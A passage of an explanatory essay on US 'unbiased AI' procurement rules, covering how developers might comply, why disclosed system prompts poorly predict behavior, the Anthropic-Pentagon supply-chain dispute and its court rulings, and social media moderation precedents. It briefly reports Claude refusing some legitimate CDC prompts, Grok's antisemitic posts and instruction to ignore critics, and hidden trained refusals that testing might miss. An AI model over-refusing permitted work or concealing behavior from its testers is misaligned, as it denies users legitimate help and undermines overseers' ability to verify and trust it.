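> Research has found no link between vaccines and autism. Since 1998, more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people have looked for one. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies have not ruled out a link. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, and researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately. But the CDC did not cite a new study that found a link, and a 2025 study of 1.2 million Danish children found no association between the aluminum in vaccines and autism. The causes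 of autism are still not fully understood.

The answer gives the conclusion, then the CDC's argument in terms its supporters would recognize, then the reasons the argument doesn't change the conclusion. It doesn't mention Kennedy's past or speculate about motives, because the user asked about vaccines. An official might still object that the model has put its own judgment above the agency's. The developer could reply that the order calls for scientific inquiry and that the official could provide the missing study, though it is less certain that a company would risk a contract by saying so.

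### When the consensus was overstated

Supporters of the mandate can point out that experts and agencies have also been too confident, and that a model trained to follow them would have repeated their mistakes. The origin of COVID-19 is their best example. In February 2020, 27 scientists publicly condemned "conspiracy theories" suggesting that the virus did not have a natural origin. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

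The possibility of a laboratory accident later became much more widely accepted. In May 2021 another group of scientists argued that an accident and natural spread from animals were both still viable explanations. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Many virologists still favor a natural origin, and the question remains open. The early critics were right that a laboratory accident deserved investigation, even if the virus turns out to have a natural origin.

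A model in 2020 should have said that most virologists expected COVID-19 to have a natural origin, that direct evidence was scarce, and that a laboratory accident was possible. Under Bayes' rule, the scientists' statement should have carried less weight than the number of signers suggested, because some of them would probably have signed whatever the truth was. One signer led an organization that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory under suspicion, and many scientists had reason to fear that talk of an accident would inflame hostility to China.

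The claim that the MMR vaccine is linked to autism came from a fraudulent study by the British researcher Andrew Wakefield, which the journal that published it later retracted. Scientists spent years testing the claim, and then tested a mercury-based preservative, aluminum, and the idea that children receive too many vaccines at once, in studies that could each have found a link. The consensus on vaccines formed through this research, whereas the confident statements about COVID-19 came within weeks of the outbreak, before anyone could carry out a comparable investigation.

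How firmly a model should answer depends more on how often the consensus has passed tests it could have failed than on the number of experts on one side, which is a poor guide.

### A fair rule for updating

Under a fair rule, a model would change its confidence by the same amount for the same evidence, whoever publishes it. If a health agency released a large, careful study that found a vaccine risk, the model should take it equally seriously under a progressive or a conservative president. If the agency announced the same conclusion without data, the model should report the announcement but barely change its confidence.

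If five departments copy one CDC page, together they provide only one piece of evidence. The same applies to medical associations that all rely on the same review. Forty studies using different populations and methods count for much more, though even they aren't fully independent if they share a source of error.

A model's recommendations can reasonably change before its beliefs do. Following a warning makes sense when the probability that it is right, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a correct warning, is greater than the harm or inconvenience of following it. If a regulator suspects that one brand of infant formula is contaminated, parents can easily switch brands, so a 5% chance of serious illness is ample reason to pass the warning on at once. Skipping a measles vaccine during an outbreak is dangerous, so a remote possibility of harm from the vaccine doesn't justify it. An official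 who calls for caution has to consider the risks of following the warning as well as the risks of ignoring it.

Developers could let outsiders check whether they follow the rule by keeping a dated record of substantial changes to a model's answers on disputed factual questions, along with the research that prompted each change. Vought's memorandum already lets agencies ask for features that make a model cite its sources, and for benchmark scores that compare honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. If an answer became less certain after an official complained and the record listed no new research, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the developer had deferred to the official. The record would also expose a developer that ignored strong new evidence because it supported the position of an administration its staff disliked.

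## A separate government model or a change to every model

A developer that changes a model's answers to satisfy the government must also decide whether to give its other customers the new answers. A developer can comply with a neutrality mandate by disclosing how the model works without changing it, adding a system prompt for government users, fine-tuning a separate version for the government, or retraining the general model.

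### The four ways to comply

Suppose an agency complains that a model brings up systemic racism whenever employees ask about the history of housing. The developer could publish the guidelines that led its raters to prefer such answers, without changing the model. It could write a system prompt for that agency telling the model to discuss causes only when asked. It could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few hundred rewritten answers and sell that copy only to agencies. Or it could change the raters' guidelines before training its next model, which would change the answers for all users.

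The cost entries in the table are rough judgments based on how each method works.

| Way to comply | Cost | Depth of change | Ease of reversal | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose and change nothing | Staff time | None | Nothing to reverse | Same answers, and more information if the documents are public |
| Add a government system prompt | Very low, apart from testing | Shallow, since the weights stay the same | Easy, within a day | None directly |
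| Fine-tune a government version | Moderate, and it recurs with every new base model | Changes the weights of one copy | Fairly easy, by switching agencies back to the general model | None, unless the developer reuses the training examples |
| Retrain the general model | Low if added to training already planned, otherwise high | Changes the weights of every copy | Slow, because it takes more training and a new release | Everyone gets the new answers |

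Retraining the general model is the most far-reaching option but not always the most expensive. Developers regularly post-train new models anyway, and adding a few pages of guidelines to that process costs little.

A company that wanted to please the administration could misuse the last three methods. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggests that a company might instruct a model to deny the effects of climate change, have it treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative, or train it on articles that deny climate science. A reader could spot the instruction in a disclosed prompt, but the training on those articles would be much harder to find.

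### What the rules allow

The rules permit all four, but the executive order accepts disclosure of a system prompt or similar documents only as a way to meet the neutrality principle. A vendor whose model gets facts wrong can't meet the truth-seeking principle by publishing its prompt.

The budget office's memorandum also makes the system prompt less important than the order suggests. Vought made it an optional "enhanced disclosure" rather than a document that agencies must request. Agencies must request model and system cards, but these usually don't include system prompts (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, *Prompt Governance?*, 2026). An agency that requests only the required documents may therefore never see the prompt.

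The memorandum applies to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency deploys, modifies or uses it, so a vendor can't avoid the principles by arguing that the agency will adjust the model later. But Vought lets agencies ask about "customizable system instructions that are additive to a base model's system prompts". He evidently expected some vendors to add instructions for government users, and he didn't require them to use the same instructions for anyone else.

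It is less clear whether such a layer can make up for a slant in the underlying model. The order tells agencies to buy only models developed according to the principles, and a strict official could argue that a neutral prompt doesn't change how a company developed its model. GSA's June draft supported that reading because its ban on partisan bias covered training as well as prompts.

GSA dropped that ban in September, but the final clause still calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure the LLM" for accuracy. Because "and" joins the three verbs, a developer whose training plainly caused inaccurate answers would have trouble defending a prompt as its only remedy. A reseller can't train the model, so its reasonable effort presumably means configuring it well. GSA seems to accept that some compliance happens after the sale. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*,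 an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that where compliance depends on configuration and deployment, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability.

Ownership complicates the third option. MeriTalk reports that the government owns custom developments a contractor creates for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. A version fine-tuned for one agency might count as a custom development. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected to similar terms in the June draft. Its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) warned that companies might have to build separate government products, and update them less often, to keep their ownership of the commercial version clear. A company could also avoid custom work and sell everyone the same model, so the ownership terms could lead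 to more separation or less, depending on the company.

### Why a prompt's text doesn't show how a model behaves

Disclosure works as oversight only if an official can read a system prompt and predict what the model will do. Neumann and colleagues examined that assumption by reviewing 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. They collected each paper's claims about what system-level instructions can achieve and sorted them by goal, such as aligning a model with someone's values or keeping its behavior stable. They compared the claims with the assumptions in policy documents, including the executive order and the budget office's memorandum.

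Papers disagree about how well instructions control a model's behavior. Some report that instructions reduce unsafe answers or bias, and that companies can use them to enforce their own policies. Others report that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, respond differently when the order or wording of the instructions changes, and sometimes follow a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one. An instruction to be neutral might therefore work on a tester's first question but fail an hour into an employee's conversation.

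A model may also receive base rules from its developer, further instructions from a reseller or integrator, and standing preferences from the user. The companies often can't see each other's instructions. If a reseller discloses its prompt, an official may read "present several views on disputed questions" without knowing that the developer has instructed the model to avoid the subject.

A company can also rewrite a prompt at any time, so an agency could end up using a different prompt from the one it approved. Neumann and colleagues criticize the budget office's framework for treating prompts as fixed documents, with no record of changes to them.

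A prompt can read as though it follows a principle without reliably producing the behavior, which has been called a "compliance illusion". Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 are an example. xAI's instruction about politically incorrect claims could have passed a review for ideological neutrality, and nobody reading it would have predicted the posts, though other instructions may have contributed to them.

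Reading prompts can still reveal good evidence of a problem, such as Grok's earlier explicit instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Trump. But a prompt that looks harmless is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

Neumann and colleagues collected other researchers' claims and ran no tests, and many of the papers they reviewed concern models that developers have since replaced, so the review can't show how often a neutrality instruction fails in a current model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, makes a similar point from experience in The New York Times' *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, where he calls control over a model's many subtle answers "a leading-edge technical problem".

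One remedy is to test the model with the system prompt in place. The memorandum lets agencies ask for the results of bias tests, but Neumann and colleagues note that it mentions system prompts in every category of enhanced disclosure except evaluations. A vendor could test its public product and sell the government a version with different instructions. The results could differ a lot, since removing the system prompt nearly halved GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers in the LessWrong replication. An agency should ask for test results from the exact configuration it is buying, and for new results when the instructions change.

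### Where government and public versions already have to differ

A government variant is a version configured or trained only for government customers. It can differ from the public product in its hosting, terms of use, refusals or political answers. GSA's clause most directly affects hosting and terms of use.

According to MeriTalk, contractors must separate government data from other customers' data and generally have to keep it on agreed premises or in cloud services that have passed the government's security review. Many vendors will therefore need a separate installation for agencies, even if it runs the same model. The clause also overrides any vendor policies or terms of service that conflict with it.

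A vendor can relax its terms of use in a contract, but a model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them until the vendor changes the weights or finds an instruction that works. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude was more about the terms of use than the model's politics. FedScoop reports that contractors must also tell GSA within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. If agencies and the public use the same model, a routine public release could trigger that requirement.

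Political answers are the only one of the four that the clause gives vendors little reason to handle separately for government, because it asks for accuracy and admitted uncertainty, which other customers also want. So a company's decision to offer a government product is not evidence that the product answers political questions differently.

### The case for a change to every model

Critics expected from the start that the order would affect public models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) described it as an attempt to "strong-arm" companies into changing their models to fit the administration's agenda.

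One reason to expect developers to change every model is that a single version is cheaper to maintain. A developer must test every fine-tuned version for accuracy, security and harmful behavior, and repeat those tests whenever it replaces the base model. A developer that releases four models a year and tunes each one separately for GSA's customers, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon would have 12 extra models to test every year. Neumann and colleagues, like Ball and Hackemann, expect multinational vendors to apply one jurisdiction's requirements everywhere for this reason.

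Resellers add to the pressure on developers to change their general models. GSA's clause covers document and productivity tools that include an LLM, and their sellers often use another company's model. BSA told GSA that these sellers cannot change how the model performs, so they may have to take a complaint to the developer if a new prompt doesn't resolve it. A developer with hundreds of resellers would probably rather fix the general model once than handle their complaints separately.

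The other reason is that most complaints about bias concern public answers. Andrew Bailey, as Missouri's attorney general, objected to what ordinary chatbots had said about Trump. Journalists test the versions that anyone can use, and politicians can share screenshots of them. Even a perfectly neutral system prompt on an agency's private installation doesn't change those public answers. The New York Times argues that it may not matter whether developers can build models that comply, because the purpose of such campaigns is to intimidate.

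A separate version also helps a vendor only if officials judge it separately. According to an article on TechYes, companies might make a "non-woke" version for the government, assuming the administration agrees to treat it as a different model from their others. The rules don't stop an official from informally holding the answers of a company's public model against the company.

### The case for keeping them separate

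The cost argument fails if a system prompt is good enough. A prompt needs testing but no training, and the same prompt can often be reused from one model to the next. Many vendors need a separate installation for agencies anyway, and adding a paragraph of instructions to it costs almost nothing. In the example above, three extra prompts would replace the 12 extra models.

Prompting is also safer for a developer's other customers. Fine-tuning a model on political answers tends to affect unrelated subjects more than prompting does, at least with right-leaning examples, so a developer that retrained its general model to satisfy one buyer would risk side effects for all of them. A university might also object to an answer that an agency prefers, and a foreign government may have its own rules. The more customers disagree, the better it is to leave the general model alone and adjust the instructions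 for each.

GSA's clause is another barrier because it prohibits contractors from using government data to train or improve a model unless the contract expressly authorizes it. Without that authorization, they can't feed answers an agency rejected into the next round of post-training. They can still write new examples on the same subject, so the barrier is useful but easy to get around.

The softer wording of the final clause also weakens the pressure that a guarantee of neutrality would put on a company to change its model as deeply as it can. A company that owes only reasonable efforts at accuracy can often keep doing what it was already doing and document it.

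If prompts work, a developer gains little by changing every model to win a contract. It would do so mainly to avoid complaints about its public answers. Customers, journalists and politicians of both parties would complain even without a neutrality mandate, but the mandate adds the threat that someone who dislikes a public answer may also control a contract.

The most likely outcome is probably a mixture of the two. A vendor that receives a complaint will change the government prompt first, because that is quick. If similar complaints continue, especially if the public makes them too, the developer will address the subject when it trains its next model. The effect on ordinary users would then be slow and hard to trace. It could also be harmless or even good, for instance if the model just stops volunteering opinions. It would be worrying if the model became vaguer for everyone about facts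 that only one government dislikes.

### How outsiders could detect a model-wide change

Testers can distinguish a change in the prompt from a change in the model by asking the same questions in the company's app and through its API, the interface that programmers use to send requests to a model. The app uses the company's system prompt, but testers using the API can usually leave the system prompt empty. If only the app's answers have changed, the cause is probably its prompt or filters. If the API's answers have changed too, the developer has probably altered the weights, although it could also have added base instructions that testers can't see. With an open-weight model, testers can rule out hidden instructions by downloading the old and new versions and running both themselves.

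Testers who find a change in a model would then need to know whether the mandate contributed to it. Models change with every release, so testers should look for changes concentrated on subjects that officials have singled out, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. They should compare these with equally disputed subjects that officials have ignored, and repeat the comparison for models from developers that don't sell to the American government.

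Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor's old model hedged on 20% of factual questions, whether or not they were about subjects named in the order. Its new model hedges on 35% of questions about the named subjects and 25% of questions about other subjects. Hedging therefore rose 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points more on the named subjects. If the same calculation gives 2 points for developers with no federal customers, general trends in the industry don't explain the remaining 8 points or so. Testers would still have to check whether the evidence on the named subjects had changed, and whether the vendor's private customers had asked for the same thing.

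GSA's change notices won't fill this gap, because a contractor is unlikely to describe a change made to satisfy officials as an increase in bias. Agencies could get better information by also asking vendors, with each disclosure, whether a change made in response to a federal complaint applies to the public version.

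## How refusals and usage limits became a partisan issue

Officials who complain about biased AI usually object to what a model says. In 2026 the Trump administration also objected to a developer's limits on how customers could use its model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Trump called the company "woke" and told every federal agency to stop using its products.

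### Four kinds of safety rule

People use "safety" to mean at least four things: refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks, refusals to produce hateful content, moral commentary, and limits on how customers may use a model. A neutrality mandate affects each differently.

Refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks are the hardest to call ideological. A model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent refuses users regardless of their politics, so the neutrality principle doesn't cover the refusal. The truth-seeking principle requires truthful answers to factual questions, and the instructions are factual, but withholding them isn't a false statement. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask which kinds of output a model's safety filters restrict, so an agency can learn about these refusals, though the principles give it little reason to object.

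At least one of Anthropic's harshest critics in government has treated cyberattacks as a security problem rather than a partisan one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

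Rules against hateful or harassing content are more likely to conflict with a neutrality mandate. A filter that blocks insults against every ethnic group is easy to defend as neutral, but one that counts using the wrong pronoun as harassment enforces a view that the executive order lists among its examples of ideology. The order also criticizes uneven rules, such as a model's refusal to celebrate the achievements of white people when it would do so for other groups. Hagendorff, who approves of rules against hateful or harassing content, agrees that they express values liberals stress most.

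Moral commentary is the most direct target, because GSA can test for "unsolicited ideological content," which describes it almost exactly. A developer can remove most lectures without making a model more dangerous, as long as the model still objects when a user plans something harmful.

Developers usually limit customers' uses of a model through contract terms. The Unbiased AI Principles concern a model's answers and how the developer shaped them, so they don't cover a customer's promise not to conduct mass surveillance. Yet such a limit provoked the most serious accusation of ideology so far.

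### Refusals and lawful use in GSA's drafts

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. Two of its terms would have affected safety rules more than its neutrality terms would have. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the draft would have barred contractors and their AI suppliers from refusing to produce outputs or perform analyses on the basis of their own discretionary policies. It would also have given the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden commercial license terms, including terms of sale that the government had already accepted.

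Read literally, the ban on discretionary refusals covers a company's refusal to do anything the law permits, whether that is writing a joke or designing a pathogen. A reseller would have found it especially hard to comply, because it can't remove refusals that another company has trained into the model.

Agencies have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. A security team may need a convincing fraudulent email to test its own staff, and a health agency may need to discuss dangerous diseases in detail. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found nothing in the record suggesting the CDC was unhappy with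 the solution. This is only one case, but it shows that a vendor can adapt a model for an expert customer and keep the right to refuse other requests.

GSA's June draft replaced the broad license with one limited to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. According to the second Mondaq analysis, the new license covered only the model's commercially available features and functions. A company could presumably have argued that its ordinary refusals were part of the product the government had agreed to buy.

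The September clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies, but it also requires contractors to report changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails. GSA had previously treated refusals mainly as an obstacle, but it now treated the loss of some of them as a risk. The clause also lets the government test for both safety and ideology. Depending on which benchmarks GSA chooses, a safety test could penalize a model for explaining how to make a toxin or for refusing a toxicologist's reasonable question.

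### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. That policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

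At first, the Pentagon did not treat those two limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. But that fall it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

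Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on governments' use of AI, and the press reported on the negotiations in January and February. The GSA draft in March would have given civilian agencies a similar term.

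Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

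Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights. He ordered every agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives", announced the designation, and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

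Many agencies complied within days, including some that have little to do with war, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission. GSA said it stood with the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". By then each side was accusing the other of politicizing a procurement decision.

The Pentagon's formal justification came after the announcement. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He wrote that the risk had grown because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

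### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

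The courts also reached opposite conclusions when they later ruled on the merits. The table draws on Lin's order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| Question | Lin's ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit's ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
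| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| What happened to the designation? | Lin set it aside | The court upheld it, 2–1 |

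One designation survived and the other didn't because the laws behind them differ. The judges also disagreed about the government's motive, which the legal difference doesn't explain, since they were considering the same events.

Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against protected speech. She noted that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and that Michael's memorandum listed the company's statements to the press among its reasons. The government also kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed using Mythos, which she noted would be strange if it suspected the company of sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected its contract term.

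Both accounts are probably partly right. The refusal started the break, as Katsas found. But a disagreement over contract terms doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's account explains that ban better, and the D.C. Circuit case concerned only the narrower designation.

The judges also emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. Katsas focused on what Anthropic builds into a model beforehand. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defense system might "fail to engage". Testing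 should catch a model that openly refuses an order, but it could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith must accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

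On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

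The full court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, and contractors can't use it in their Pentagon work. Lin ruled against the wider bans, so other agencies may use Claude. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks".

### A commercial dispute presented as an ideological one

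The government's legal arguments are good evidence that the dispute was not really about ideology. In California, its lawyers argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", and in Washington they won by persuading two judges that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term. If that is correct, the company was excluded because of the contract term, and "woke" only described the president's opinion of it.

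Neither of Anthropic's limits favors a party. Both would bind a Democratic president in the same way, so they would pass a version of the swap test. Support for the company didn't follow party lines neatly either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) also filed one.

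Amodei, too, attributed the contract dispute partly to party loyalty, and he may have been right. In an internal memo that the press later published, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping its usage limits.

### Private limits as political choices

The opposing argument is that elected officials should decide what the military may do. Congress and the president make the laws on surveillance and war, and an unelected company that forbids a lawful use replaces their judgment with its own. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

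Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses, which leaves commanders uncertain whether the system will work. Michael gave the court an example, saying that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

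This argument works better against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Amodei defended the surveillance limit by arguing that the law is out of date, which is a political opinion, and Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". On autonomous weapons, he argued mainly that Claude makes too many mistakes. Experts could test that claim, and if Claude became reliable enough, the company's stated reason would no longer apply.

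But a political choice isn't necessarily partisan, and the government has ordinary ways to challenge it. It can buy from someone else, as Lin said it was free to do, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Congress could also settle the matter by passing a law on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. Thayer's argument is a much better reason to end a contract than to punish a company for the terms it offered.

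### Consequences for neutrality rules

Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited the Unbiased AI Principles when acting against Anthropic, and the Pentagon's case did not depend on a model having given a slanted answer. So the dispute is not evidence that neutrality clauses make models deferential. The Vanguard USA notes that the Pentagon's October contract templates, which enforce the principles, have no stated connection to the case.

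The president called a ban on autonomous weapons "woke", which shows how far officials will stretch the neutrality mandate's terms. The executive order uses "woke" in its title and defines ideology mostly by example. Given how broadly the president applies the word, a vendor can't assume that reviewers will confine "ideological" to the order's examples.

The dispute also changes what a vendor could lose by displeasing officials. Neutrality clauses generally give vendors written notice and a chance to correct the problem, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic immediately and heard objections afterwards. Anthropic estimated that all the penalties together would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In the earlier illustrative calculation, putting $2 billion at stake instead of $50 million would raise the yearly gain from deferring from $750,000 to $30 million. The actual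 harm was probably much smaller, because Lin blocked most of the penalties within a month and the company's reported valuation passed $900 billion after the exclusion.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. These groups supported Anthropic's side of the case, and their statements are evidence that people in the industry were afraid, but not that any company changed a model.

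The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" matters more for safety training than the neutrality principles do. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever the developer's reasons. The same reasoning could apply to a model that refuses to help design a biological weapon, a refusal that the neutrality principles don't cover. The secretary must still find a risk to national security and conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but judges give such findings considerable deference.

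A developer that wants to keep its usage limits now has a reason to write them into the contract but not train them into the government variant. The Pentagon could then test the model and confirm that it never refuses. But Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to follow the contract. Hegseth would also still object, because he opposed the limits even as contract terms.

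## What happened to social media trust and safety teams

Several years before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, social media companies faced similar accusations of passing off political views as safety. Their trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules on content and abuse. Much of this work, such as removing spam and images of child abuse, is uncontroversial. But the teams also acted against false claims about vaccines and elections, which made them and the academics who worked with them targets for Republicans.

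### How moderation became a partisan dispute

Platforms had rules against false claims before the pandemic. According to the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Facebook began fact-checking misleading claims about elections in 2016 and removing some false health claims in 2018.

In 2020 these rules began to affect major political arguments. Facebook demoted what it called conspiracy theories about the origin of COVID-19, which is still unresolved. A month before the presidential election, several platforms suppressed a report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, because they believed the story came from a Russian hacking operation, but the laptop was genuine.

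Critics could also point to odder mistakes. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that the posts cited in court included a meme of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio pointing at a television. Facebook's algorithms also blocked public health messages from the Wyoming Department of Health. A crude filter probably explains that better than political bias does, but the rules still sometimes blocked the kind of information they were meant to protect.

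The critics also claimed that the government was directing the removals, and officials did try to influence them. In 2021 White House staff pressed Facebook to suppress posts that discouraged vaccination. The director of digital strategy, annoyed that Facebook had left one post up, complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another official wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". In public, the White House raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post.

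Other contacts were milder. The CDC pointed out example posts, but platforms often asked it to check specific claims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation, usually stating that it would not reward or punish a platform for its decision. Elizabeth Prelogar, the Biden administration's solicitor general, described the contacts as a "back-and-forth" in which the two sides often shared goals and sometimes disagreed, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. This description fits the CDC's fact checks, but not a complaint from an official whose colleagues were talking about new laws.

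### What the Supreme Court decided

Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government in May 2022, and five social media users joined them. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a district judge in Louisiana, barred officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court kept a narrower version of his order. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three.

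Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion is about standing, the rule that people who sue must have an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of at least one defendant's actions.

The plaintiffs couldn't show that government pressure had caused the platforms' moderation decisions, largely because the platforms had their own reasons to act. Facebook announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also told the White House several times that a post it had flagged broke no rule. The contacts had become much less frequent by the time the plaintiffs sued.

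Barrett added that many of Doughty's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous". For example, Doughty had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. The evidence he cited was about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had only told an official where to report similar accounts.

The majority in *Murthy v. Missouri* accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions. It did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, or how much encouragement turns a company's decision into the government's. Alito (2024), dissenting with two other justices, repeated Doughty's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". According to The Regulatory Review, the core question after the ruling is whether anyone can win a case about informal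 government pressure on platforms.

Chatbot users would find such a case even harder to bring. A person whose post is removed knows which post it was and when it disappeared. Someone who suspects that officials made a model vaguer about a subject would have to link one answer among millions to a particular official's pressure, when the developer had changed many things in the model at once. The developer would be in a better position to sue, as Anthropic was, because it knows what officials asked for.

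### The Stanford Internet Observatory

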